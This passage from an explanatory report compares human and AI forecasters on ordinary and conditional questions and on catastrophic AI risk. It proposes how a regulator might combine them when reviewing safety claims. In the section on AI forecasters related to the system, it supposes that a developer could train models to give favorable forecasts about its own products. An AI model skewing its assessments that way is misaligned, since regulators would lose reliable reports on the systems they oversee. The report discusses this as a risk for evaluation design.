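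The two studies also found errors in opposite directions. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a written test, and then expected it to help novices with lab work more than it did. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. But correcting for this by raising everyone's forecast of AI's usefulness would have made the Active Site forecasts worse.

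#### Did people update as they had said they would?

Active Site wanted the forecasters to state in advance how each possible result would change their estimate of outbreak risk. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues give median conditional forecasts for a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The real trial came out close to the 5% scenario, and the forecasters' new median was 0.2%. As a group, they therefore ended up close to their conditional forecast of 0.3%, although that forecast was about a different trial.

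This doesn't show that individuals made the forecasts they had said they would. Parry and colleagues report no person-by-person comparison, and the medians can match even if individual forecasts differ from what people said. Suppose three forecasters say they will go to 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.9%, and later report 0.9%, 0.3% and 0.1%, respectively. The median is 0.3% both times, but only the second forecaster did what she said she would.

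The 30 people who didn't change their forecast are hard to judge for the same reason. Some may have expected a result near 5%, and others may have thought the trial was weak evidence about outbreaks. The forecasters cut their estimates of the chance that novices could complete a full protocol for making a virus by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk, which seems reasonable because an outbreak depends on many other things. A trial can therefore be very informative about one part of a safety case and hardly affect the forecast of a catastrophe.

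### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it asks 500 yes-or-no questions, half generated by a program from data such as stock prices and half taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Based on the trend, the two were projected to be equal in November 2026.

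AI caught up sooner. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system equaled superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system searches the news, uses a supervisor agent to reconcile conflicting forecasts, and then applies statistical corrections. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that its tests could no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

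Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the result, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from that round to compare those people with systems that answered different questions two years later. The objection is fair, and the institute lists it among its own caveats. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

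Metaculus's FutureEval contest avoids the problem of old human scores by using a current human team. In the second quarter of 2025, the site's professional forecasters led the bots by 20 points. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large leads as evidence that humans were still ahead, but by spring 2026 the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points (Metaculus's 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 to a bot lead of 2.37). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten of the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots that summer (p = 0.935).

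In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws his claim of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the question. On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters now seem roughly as good as the best people, but a sponsor still has to choose them carefully. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

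#### Forecasting without a market price

ForecastBench shows its tournament entrants the current market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention copying.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by simply submitting the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

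The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus puts all of these results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
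| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most safety claims have no market price, so the first row is a reason for caution about putting safety questions to a plain chatbot. It may understate how well specialized systems perform, because the institute's own models had no search tools. A sponsor should ask the supplier of an AI forecaster for the system's record on questions where it could not see a market price.

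### AI forecasters on conditional questions

Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that when the institute tested this around the end of 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. They seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question meant. His account comes from conversations with people at the institute, and he gives no scores, sample size or list of models, so readers can't tell how much worse the systems did.

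In November 2026, the people he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They are preparing a benchmark that should allow a better comparison within a few months. They expect AI to improve gradually rather than suddenly. At least three companies already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

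Similarly, in the Freeciv experiments, Li and colleagues found that the models with the best ordinary forecasts were not consistently the best at predicting what an intervention would do.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues from the same game that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. A model can do well by extrapolating a steady trend, and then be badly overconfident when a war or a change of government breaks it. Lee and colleagues cite the paper's finding that, on the longest-range forecasts of how much money a civilization would have, about half of the outcomes fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast. This weakness matters for rare safety failures, because a claim that fails after a long run of sound ones is a similar break in a trend.

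#### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The most ambitious use of AI forecasters for safety so far is a public dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. The institute explains the method in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The dashboard uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with at most one model per family. At launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs weekly, and each model does its own web research and gives its reasons and main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

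On September 10, the models forecast a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. A panel of human experts who answered a similar question that spring gave a 2% chance by 2050.

The dashboard also includes conditional forecasts. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have on the capabilities index six months later. It then estimates the risk again, assuming faster progress that puts this score at the 75th percentile of its forecast. Under that assumption, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

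The factor is conditional, not causal, since rapid progress might also be a sign of lax regulation or fierce competition. Each model also uses its own 75th percentile, so the models don't all make the same assumption.

Nobody will know for years whether 1.42 was the right size, but the institute could soon check whether the models revise their forecasts as they predicted. The index score for March 10, 2027 will be public within days of that date. If it is near a model's 75th percentile, the institute could rerun that model with the score and other news up to March, and see whether its forecast of a catastrophe has risen by about as much as it predicted. The dashboard replaces its models as better ones appear, so the institute would have to keep access to the September versions.

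### Putting together a mixed panel

Suppose the agency wants to forecast how likely the invented claim is to fail if accepted, and recruits three domain experts, three superforecasters and three AI forecasters. Each group has a different weakness, so it makes sense to give them partly different jobs.

The experts should go first and write down what they know about the claim, such as what the tests left out and how an attacker might get past the safeguards. Experts are worth including despite the virologists' poor forecasts in the Active Site survey, because they are still the most likely to notice a flaw in a test report. The other six should receive these notes without the experts' probabilities, so that a figure like the virologists' 40% doesn't influence them.

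Before asking for forecasts, the agency should check that the forecasters understand the question. It can show them the four outcomes of the invented example and ask for the failure rate among accepted claims. Anyone who answers 3% or 15% instead of 5% has misread the question. This check takes a minute and would catch the kind of confusion Alexander describes.

All nine should then forecast alone and without seeing a market price. An AI forecaster that searches the web may find the market by itself, and if it copies the price, the panel can no longer serve as a check on manipulation of the market. The agency should ask for the chances of acceptance, of failure given acceptance and of failure given rejection. AI forecasters can answer each question in a separate conversation, so the agency can test whether their answers are coherent. It can do this before the outcome is known, as Andrews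 and Sarkar did with forecasts of stock returns several years ahead.

The first forecasts of failure given acceptance might look like this:

| Group | Forecasts | Group median |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 8%, 15%, 20% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 3%, 5%, 6% | 5% |
| AI forecasters | 2%, 2%, 3% | 2% |

The median of all nine forecasts is 5%. AI forecasts are cheap, so the agency may be tempted to collect many more. If it ran each AI system ten times and got the same answer each time, it would have 36 forecasts with a median of 2%, and the human panelists' forecasts would have little effect on the result. Taking the median of the three group medians avoids this and gives 5% however many times the agency runs the AI systems.

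If the expert who said 20% has found a way past the safeguards, the agency needs to know, whatever the panel's median is. A sensible rule would require anyone whose forecast is more than three times the median, or less than a third of it, to explain their forecast in writing before the second round.

In the second round, the panel discusses the reasons and everyone forecasts again. The agency should keep the forecasts from both rounds. In the Active Site study, forecasts of outbreak risk were much closer together after people had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. If a panel converges without a trial result to learn from, its members may only be copying the most confident person.

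#### AI forecasters related to the system

An AI forecaster may come from the same developer as the system it judges, or even be an earlier version of that system. If both were trained on similar data with similar methods, the forecaster may overlook the weaknesses that the developer's tests missed. The developer could also train its models to give favorable forecasts about its own products. Abaluck wants the regulator's forecasters to work independently of one another, but he would build them on the leading developers' models, so they could have the same problems.

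The models on the institute's dashboard came from only two developers, and the choice of developer affects the result. For a catastrophe by 2050, forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the forecasts from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro must each have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. The median would therefore be between 6% and 7.5% for OpenAI's two models and between 3% and 4.5% for Anthropic's two. An agency that dropped one company's models could change its forecast by up to a factor of two, though this is not evidence that either company's models are biased.

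For the official forecast, the agency should exclude models from the developer whose claim it is reviewing, and should draw on models from at least three developers so that more than one remains after the exclusion. It can still run the excluded models separately and compare their forecasts with the official one. It can also give each AI forecaster the same safety case twice, once with the real developer's name and once with a competitor's. If the forecast changes with the name, it isn't based only on the evidence, but an unchanged forecast is only weak reassurance, since a model might recognize its own developer's work without the name.

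Leaving out the developer's models doesn't make the rest independent, because they may all have been given the same test report and been trained on much the same internet text. If the errors of four models have a correlation of 0.8, their forecasts together count as only about 1.2 independent forecasts. The same concern applies to people, and an expert who used to work for the developer should disclose it.

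#### Keeping score

The agency should keep separate track records for ordinary and conditional questions, because AI forecasters in particular may be much better at ordinary ones. It could build a conditional record fairly quickly by asking about smaller decisions, such as whether a software update will cause a reported fault within a month if a company approves it.

The agency can also compare each forecaster's conditional forecasts with her later beliefs, a person-by-person comparison missing from the Active Site study. Before the laboratory's trial, each forecaster says what she will believe about the safety claim after each possible result. When the result arrives, the agency asks her again before reminding her of her earlier answer. A forecaster who said she would go from 5% to 20% after a bad trial, but stays at 5%, should explain why. She may have a good reason, such as a flaw in the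 trial, but if this keeps happening, the agency should give less weight to her conditional forecasts.

Once the records are long enough to show how accurate each forecaster is, the agency can weight the forecasters differently for each question. An AI system that predicts the agency's decisions well but does badly on conditional questions could keep estimating the chance that the agency will accept a claim, while the superforecasters estimate the chance that an accepted claim will fail.
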